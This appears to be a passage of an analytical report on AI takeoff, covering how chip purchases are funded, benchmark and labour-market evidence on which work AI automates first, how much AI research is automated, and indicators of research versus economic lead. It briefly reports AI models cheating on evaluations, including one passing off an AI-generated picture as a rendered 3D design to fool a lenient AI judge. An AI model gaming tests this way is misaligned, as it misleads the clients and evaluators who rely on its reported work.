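The table's last column also shows the effect of investors paying in advance. Their money makes AI better sooner, but it reduces the boost that deployment income would otherwise give, because that income has to replace the investors' money before it can pay for anything more.

Customers fund an AI company's chip purchases only to the extent that its revenue exceeds its running costs. Suppose a company takes in $20 billion in a year, spends $14 billion on running its models and paying its staff, and buys $30 billion of chips. Its customers have paid for $6 billion of those chips, or a fifth, and investors and lenders have paid for the rest.

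Real companies' figures are harder to interpret. Auditors check the annual accounts of listed companies, including the largest cloud providers and chip makers, so the totals for past capital spending are fairly reliable. But those totals also include warehouses, offices and computing unrelated to AI, which the accounts rarely separate clearly. Spending plans for future years and announced totals, such as the one for OpenAI's Stargate project, are not audited.

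Revenue figures are even less certain. Private AI developers often report annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. This figure is unaudited and, at a fast-growing company, well above what customers paid over the past year. Some chip makers and cloud providers also invest in AI developers that then buy their products. The suppliers count these purchases as revenue, although the money came from an investor and not from anyone using AI.

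Fast growth in computing power would require outside money even if every chip paid for itself. METR's simpler model assumes computation will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If computation per dollar improves by 28% a year, as it did between 2006 and 2022, spending must roughly double every year. If each year's chips take two years to earn back their full cost, this year's income equals what companies spent two years ago, which is about a quarter of this year's bill. Investors have to cover the other three-quarters.

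If spending grew by 22% a year, the rate Davidson assumes for human investment after people wake up to AI, customers would pay for about two-thirds of the chips with the same two-year delay. Faster growth in computing power therefore depends more on what investors expect and less on what AI has already earned. This makes a boom in data-centre construction weak evidence that the money loop is working, because investors may be paying for AI that they expect to automate office work or research.

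## Is software work being automated ahead of other occupations?

Spending on data centres reflects what investors expect AI to automate. Researchers study what it already automates by testing it on real tasks, recording who uses it, measuring what its users produce and tracking employment. Much of this evidence is about programmers, who are also the closest stand-in for AI researchers in public data.

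Software work is well ahead of other occupations on tests that a computer can score and in some usage data. It has no clear lead over other office work, such as writing and customer service, on whole projects or in effects on jobs.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known evidence that software work is being automated ahead of other work is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do each task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

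In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's cheating. The newest models have therefore reached the limit of what this test can measure, and it is not known how far they exceed it.

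A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean AI can do two days of a programmer's job. The professionals METR hires have about five years of experience on average but have never seen the project, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the code. Success is also uneven among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

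METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), METR's horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures on tasks where AI has to look at a screen and operate a computer as a person would. At that ratio, an AI that could handle five hours of software work could handle only three to seven and a half minutes of screen work.

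Both horizons were doubling about twice a year. A 40- to 100-fold difference is five to seven doublings, so screen work was about three years behind software. If both now double every four months, the lag would be closer to two years.

Three years is a long time in the takeoff models. At the pace Davidson assumed for progress without AI's help, effective compute would grow by one and a half orders of magnitude in that time. At the pace in METR's simpler model, it would grow by more than three orders of magnitude. In the worked example, a research lead of that size cut takeoff from over three years to less than two. But operating a screen is only one part of office work, and AI can often avoid it by exchanging data directly with other programs.

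AI has also improved at screen work since February. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model earned a partial-credit score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores can't be converted into a time horizon, so the lag may have changed a lot since Epoch AI's comparison.

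### Tests across many occupations

OpenAI's GDPval test covers a much wider range of work, with 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and experts compare the AI's result with a professional's.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the test shortly after OpenAI released it, and in later results the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. If these scores carried over to real work, AI could already do much of the work in dozens of occupations, and software would have little room for a lead. Epoch AI doubts that they do, because the economic effects of AI were still small. Its explanation is that the tasks that suit a benchmark are tidy and have a clear end, unlike most real work.

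Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead tests AI on whole projects. It uses 240 finished projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. AI gets the same brief and files, and three trained reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

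| Date | Best AI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The runners-up were far behind, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, so the latest jump depends on a single model.

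Some of the rise also comes from better conditions for the AI rather than better models, though the new conditions are a fair way to measure what AI can do now. At the start, the researchers gave each agent up to $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also gave the agents over 30 professional applications and added a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

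The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with Scale, says the rate doubles every three months. That matches the results so far, but the rate can double only once more, to 83%, because a second doubling would exceed 100%. The test leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, so AI that completes 41% of the projects cannot necessarily do 41% of remote work.

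GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave opposite impressions of AI's abilities in late 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. A well-specified report is much easier for AI to produce than a set of architectural files that must be consistent with each other. Among failed projects at the index's launch, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. In some, the design of a house changed from one 3D view to the next.

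Neither test clearly shows whether software is ahead. At launch, AI succeeded mostly at sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval, and not at programming. But a 2.5% success rate on 240 projects is only six successes, far too few to rank fields. A single automation rate for all fields also doesn't show whether their order changed later.

Time horizons don't provide a common scale either, so we can't say that software is, for example, ten times ahead of design. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, AI's success rate rose slightly as the projects got longer. AI could finish some digital art and coding that takes a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. METR's central assumption, that tasks which take people longer are harder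 for AI, holds for code but not for this mixture of work.

### The same model in different jobs

Comparing successive models from the same company avoids some of these problems, because it shows where the newer one improved. OpenAI's announcement gives these scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software, through a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
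| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The scores themselves mean little, since the people who write a test decide how hard it is. Gains in scores are more informative, though companies choose which test results to publish. The largest gain was 23 points, in business workflows, followed by 21 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. Scores on the other two coding tests rose by only 1 and 6 points.

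Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found a less even pattern. Astra tied for first place on its index of coding agents, seven points above GPT-5.6 Sol. But on its version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less work on each task rather than being less capable.

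Yet on another test, which consists of office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra gained about 90 points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. Better coding therefore does not reliably come with better work elsewhere, but these results do not support the view that developers are neglecting everything except code.

An Epoch AI researcher also gave AI three tasks from his own job and guessed when it would have a 50% chance of doing each to his satisfaction on the first attempt (Epoch AI, 2026).

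- **Rebuilding the website for *GATE*.** AI produced a working site whose predictions were often wrong. He expected success by late 2027.
- **Publishing a finished article online.** One agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes. He expected success by mid-2028.
- **Writing an article from supplied data.** After two rounds of comments, the draft still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again. He expected success in late 2028 or early 2029.

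He found writing the article much easier than building the website, but expected AI to learn to build the website at least a year earlier. This is one person's guess about three tasks, but it gives a rough estimate of software's lead over other office work when AI has to produce results that someone would use.

Nine months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None yet met the organisation's standard for an employee, even though two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

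### Who uses AI

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of different occupations. In the first edition, from February 2025, about 37% of conversations concerned computer and mathematical work, which employed about 3.4% of American workers. In the January 2026 edition, the share was still about a third. On this evidence, software is well ahead of other occupations, with a share of use around ten times its share of employment.

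But Claude is especially popular with programmers. A 2025 study of consumer use of ChatGPT found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming, roughly in line with programmers' share of employment, and that writing was the most common use at work. The study left out business accounts and companies' own software, where programmers are probably more common. The size of software's apparent lead therefore depends mostly on which customers are counted.

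The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months running into 2026.

This survey's answers describe firms rather than occupations, so they can show that AI adoption is spreading but not whether programmers are ahead of accountants in adopting it. A bakery that uses AI to write its advertisements counts the same as a software company that runs thousands of agents.

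Freelance clients now want AI in more kinds of work too, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers' contracts, so both benefit from the message that AI creates work. Still, the findings suggest that heavy use of AI in an occupation can go along with more paid human work in it.

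### More code, but not as many more products

In 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were automating software work, which should let programmers produce much more.

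That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has had trouble repeating the experiment. METR (2026) reports that developers left some tasks out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed them up. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes its benefit look smaller than it is. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measures their productivity. METR is changing the design and considering other methods, such as analysing records of what coding agents do.

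These difficulties are a sign of how much programmers use AI. They also mean that the most rigorous method for measuring AI's benefit works worst in programming, the occupation that uses AI most.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output instead of time. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, fix what breaks and find users.

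A simple calculation shows how strong this bottleneck is. Suppose that releases depend on coding and all other work multiplied together, as in the simplified production functions that Davidson uses, and that only coding increased. If 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases, coding accounts for only about a quarter of what it takes to ship software. The true share may be higher, because some of the extra code may be of little use and teams may not yet have reorganised their work.

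This kind of evidence doesn't allow a fair comparison with other occupations, because programmers leave public records of every change they make, while lawyers and managers don't. If AI doubled the number of contracts lawyers drafted but barely changed how many deals they completed, hardly anyone outside the firms would know. Software could be ahead of other occupations in producing drafts but level with them in finished products.

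### Jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most discussed evidence on employment, in an update of their Stanford study known as "Canaries". They found that by August 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general.

This group of occupations includes software developers and others, such as customer service agents. A gap for the whole group is evidence that AI affects exposed jobs before unexposed ones, but not that it affects programmers first.

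The cause of the gap is also disputed, and it is hardest to establish in software. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Also from 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years. Each of these could have reduced the hiring of junior programmers without AI. Congress reversed the tax change for domestic work in 2025, but the gap remained a year later, so the tax change alone probably does not explain it. Higher interest rates and the earlier hiring boom are harder to rule out.

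Freelance work should react to automation faster than employment, since a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting projects. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories.

| Category | Fall in postings |
|---|---|
| Writing | 32% |
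| IT and networking | 27% |
| Translation | 20% |

IT and networking is related to software development but distinct from it, and its fall is between those for writing and translation. All three kinds of work are sold on the same platform, so this is about as close as the evidence comes to a like-for-like comparison, and technical work does not stand out in it.

Upwork's managers said that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so AI is learning to complete the kind of work that clients are buying less of. Entry-level postings fell the most, by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

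A fall across the whole market could have other causes, such as clients moving to other platforms or cutting their budgets, so AI may not account for all of it. Some demand has also shifted to other kinds of work. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% from a year earlier, while average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that clients spent about 65% more on such work.

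### Why software may look further ahead than it is

Most of the benchmarks on which AI does better at software than at other work have answers that a computer can check. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. A long time horizon therefore shows that AI can write code that passes these checks, but not that the code would meet a colleague's standards.

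Automatic scoring can be misleading for other work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers on older models. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%.

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D. It made a crude 3D model and, instead of rendering it, submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still weak at operating that kind of software, so an AI judge can miss it. Automatic scores can therefore overstate AI's ability in any occupation, but researchers rely on them most in software, where they cost little.

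Programmers also tend to try new tools early, and few rules stop them. Some of software's lead in AI use therefore reflects faster adoption rather than a difference in what AI can do. For example, AI may be able to do nearly as much of an insurance clerk's work as of a programmer's, even if the clerk's office hasn't installed it yet.

Part of the lead is real, however, because work that is easy to score is also easier to train AI on. Epoch AI points out that it is hard to train AI to write better because people disagree about what good writing is. The United States also has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs that pay around $70,000. By that rough count, employers spend about nine times as much on software engineers as on writers, which gives AI companies a strong reason to automate coding first.

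## How much of AI research itself has been automated?

AI companies can use AI in their own research as soon as it is good enough, and some publish figures on how much of the work it does. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers accepted into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. People still chose what to work on and which results to trust. How much AI has sped up research is much less clear than how much code it writes.

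### The parts of the job

O\*NET, the American survey of what workers do, is too coarse to track how much of AI research has been automated. One task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead proposes a list of more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies. Its three authors rated how much AI automated each task in June 2026, on a scale from 0 to 5.

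| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

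The authors say the ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research, and AI might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues.

Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the tasks into six groups: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Running, for example, includes watching training runs for trouble and keeping large clusters of chips working. The levels in the next table are rough estimates based on the evidence beside them, not Epoch AI's ratings.

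| Group | Evidence from 2026 | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | People set research priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI | 1 to 2 |
| Design | Agents propose sensible hypotheses but test them badly | 2 to 3 |
| Build | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code | 4 |
| Run | Agents set up, repair and use rented chips without help | 3 to 4 |
| Analyse | Agents draw sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests | 2 |
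| Communicate | Agents write complete papers that experts find hard to follow | 2 to 3 |

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this order. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Building and running

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that its records attribute to Claude. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company considers 80% conservative, because its records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

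Claude has also improved at open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Its success rate on the most open-ended ones reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days.

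Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so the 76% success rate depends on how accurate those judgments were. Engineers also give Claude different problems from month to month, which can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Research without a score to improve

Most tests of automated AI research give an agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

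The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented graphics processors. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team, since 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

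The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the agents' starting hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but said the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several detectors without success and argued that no such detector could work, a conclusion its reviewer called a "huge leap".

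An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can already recognise bad research and only needs to learn to repair it. If that were true, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers.

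To check whether the problem was specific to one model, the team gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real-world dataset, which the Claude agents had mostly failed to do, but it made no new contribution and used up its whole budget in just over two days.

The study has clear limits. It covers two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the research questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving well-defined measures, the agents' failures matter less.

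Anthropic's agents did much better than Kirgis's when they studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem in both studies, but in Anthropic's they also wrote a scoring rule, which gave the agents a clear measure of progress.

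Anthropic also looked for signs of judgement in Claude, using 129 sessions in which its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. In November 2025, its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's next move 51% of the time, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64%. But in 127 other sessions, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude might be a useful adviser to a researcher who is about to make a mistake, but if it replaced the researcher, it would often replace good decisions with worse ones.

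### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale for its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude worked at the "leads" level on less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and on 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records.

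Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports two problems that Anthropic acknowledges with the method: AI companies have no standard way to measure how much of their R&D work AI leads, and AI may be a poor judge of work that AI produced.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. The index counts a task as led by AI only once it reaches level 4, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from just below that threshold to just above it. In that case, the February figure would have understated how much AI was already doing.

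The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) also overstates what the 26% measures. Reporting on a paper whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, it describes the 26% as work that AI completed while people oversaw only its general direction, but at level 4 a person also corrects the work and approves the result.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", the goal it had set for that month. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not require the intern to handle the kind of open-ended question that Kirgis's agents failed on. People still set the company's research priorities.

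Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the AI intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So "automated" here seems to mean that the AI's role is somewhere between collaborating and leading.

The technology writer Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's data as evidence against an imminent explosion in AI progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) adds newer figures on the longest research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI. Naam found that the length of these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had expected. It would have roughly doubled if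 it had followed the trend on METR's tests, where task length doubles about every four months.

His main point is that work inside a company is messier than a benchmark. But the slow growth may also be because staff give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which could keep the success rate flat while AI gets better. Four months is also a short period. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes almost all the evidence in this field as coming from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

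### From code to research speed

If AI wrote 80% of the code and research consisted only of writing code, people would have a fifth of the work left and could work five times as fast. But most researchers also choose questions, design experiments, interpret results and discuss them with colleagues.

If coding takes 40% of researchers' time, AI that does 80% of the coding does 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of the whole job. The other 68% takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, 60% of the job would remain, and research would go only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This 1.7-fold speedup is Davidson's minimum gain for 40% automation. Programmers call the limit on speedup from automating part of a job Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck.

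The table shows how much faster research would go for different shares of time spent coding. People also need time to check AI's code, so the middle column assumes that checking takes half as long as writing the code themselves would have.

| Share of research time spent coding | AI does 80% of coding, no checking | AI does 80% of coding, with checking | AI does all coding, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
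| 20% | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.25× |
| 40% | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 60% | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× |

Even these numbers may be too high, because AI could write 80% of the lines without doing 80% of the coding work. It may write the long, routine parts while people write the short, difficult ones.

Anthropic's figures show another problem with counting lines. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people and other software wrote a fifth of that code, they wrote 1.6 times as much as the engineer used to merge in total. Claude therefore added a lot of code to what people were already producing, and much of it may be code that nobody would otherwise have written. The share of code that AI writes can keep rising like this without AI taking over any more of people's work.

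Some of the extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years of research.

Researchers can get past the limit of 1.7 if they change how they work. When code takes little effort to write, they can build a tool to answer a question they would once have settled by argument, or try ten versions of an idea instead of carefully choosing one. Davidson's maximum gain of 4.6 times for 40% automation allows for this kind of substitution. But trying ten versions takes about ten times as much experiment compute, so researchers can't achieve a gain that large if chips are already scarce.

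In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic calls this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

With a fixed mix of tasks, a fourfold gain cuts working time by three-quarters. But the index shows Claude leading only about 1% of the work at around that time, so nearly all the saving would have had to come from tasks that people still directed closely. That is possible but seems unlikely.

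### Whether AI is improving faster

Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs chips. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, a fourfold gain in research labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast at their median values. In METR's simpler model, with the exponents used earlier, the figure is about 1.3. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and the supply of chips grows as before, overall AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

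A change of that size would be hard to see in the noisy record of AI capabilities, and Anthropic at first found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), a forum post, shows how much such findings depend on the choice of starting point. Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and allowed the slope to change at a chosen model. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the slope changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends mostly on the jump of about eight points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came out two months later.

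Later evidence makes an acceleration more likely. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* (2026) that Anthropic has since acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. He concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But *When AI builds itself* uses that term only for AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and a doubled pace with people in charge falls well short of that.

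METR studied the question from inside Anthropic. According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR used Anthropic's private data and the company's own capability index instead of Epoch AI's public one, so outsiders can check little of this.

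If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old speed. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), well above the factor of 1.2 that the equations give for a fourfold gain in labour. The gap could mean that research depends less on chips than the models assume, that AI helps more than staff reported in March (Claude has improved since then), or that the doubling is smaller than it looks.

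In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to InfoCom, only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models. If each agent did as much as a researcher, Anthropic would have had several times as much research labour as the rest of the field. Even a doubling in the pace of research suggests that each agent added far less than a person.

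These readings lead to very different forecasts. In September, Naam saw no sign of acceleration and estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project updated its timelines, and TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), describes many people reconsidering theirs. He puts the chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. But he argues that METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so forecasters who believed the companies had little reason to change their minds.

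Google and OpenAI have made similar claims, with fewer numbers and no figure for speed. The Random Archivist's *2027* (2026), a personal blog, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of getting onto a self-improvement "treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. In November, OpenAI rated its newest Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement.

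## Which measurements would show whether research or the economy is leading?

Company figures are consistent with very different forecasts, so it helps to work out in advance what to expect if AI research is automated before the wider economy, and if it is automated after. Both orders eventually raise the same numbers, including research speed, AI revenue, chip production and world output, but they differ in which rise first.

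### What each order predicts

If research leads, AI first speeds up work at AI companies. Software then improves faster, the companies use better models internally than they sell, and revenue, economic output and chip production rise later. If the economy leads, AI first takes over ordinary office work. AI companies earn more revenue from many industries, economic output grows faster, and the companies spend the income on chips before AI does much of their research.

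A single measurement seldom shows whether research or the economy is leading. In the worked example, suppose that AI can do 40% of economy-wide tasks and that firms use it for all of them. By Davidson's minimum rule, output is 1.7 times as high wherever the research curve lies, so output alone cannot show which is ahead. But effective compute grows about 18-fold a year if research is one order of magnitude ahead, 7-fold if the curves coincide and 4-fold if research is behind.

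| Indicator | If research leads | If the economy leads | Published reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift inside AI laboratories | Rises earlier and further than in other office work | Rises no earlier than in other office work | Yes: Anthropic's research staff reported about fourfold in March 2026 |
| Growth of software efficiency on fixed compute | Speeds up | Stays at its old pace or slows | Partly: estimates run from 1.7-fold to fivefold a year, but compute was growing too |
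| Gap between internal and released models | Widens, as companies put their best models to work on research | Stays small, as companies need customers' money | Partly: Anthropic limits its strongest model's abilities in AI research, which gives no size for the gap |
| AI revenue outside software | Trails spending on chips | Rises first and pays for many of the chips | Partly: about a third of Claude conversations concern computer and mathematical work, but that measures use, not revenue |
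| Productivity and output growth | Stay near their trend until late | Rise for years before AI can do most research | Yes: world output has recently grown by about 3% a year |
| Chip production | Stays near its trend until late | Rises far above its trend as AI income grows | Partly: investment in computing was about 0.2% of world output around 2025 |
| Use of compute | Shifts towards AI researchers inside the company | Shifts towards customers | Partly: about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 |

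The next table gives the practical difficulties with each indicator.

| Indicator | Who can see it | How late it arrives | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift inside AI laboratories | The company, and outsiders if it reports the figure | Within months | Staff misjudge their own speed, or AI adds work of little value |
| Growth of software efficiency on fixed compute | Companies, and outside researchers who test released models | Months, once a new model is ready to test | More experiment compute can look like better research |
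| Gap between internal and released models | The company, and evaluators with early access | Often not until release | Safety delays or a shortage of chips can also hold back a release |
| AI revenue outside software | Companies and their investors | A few months | Suppliers' investments can come back to them as sales |
| Productivity and output growth | Everyone | Years, because firms adopt AI slowly | Work that AI makes very cheap adds little to measured output |
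| Chip production | Chip makers, and readers of their accounts | About two years if it needs new factories | Investors may pay for chips before AI earns anything |
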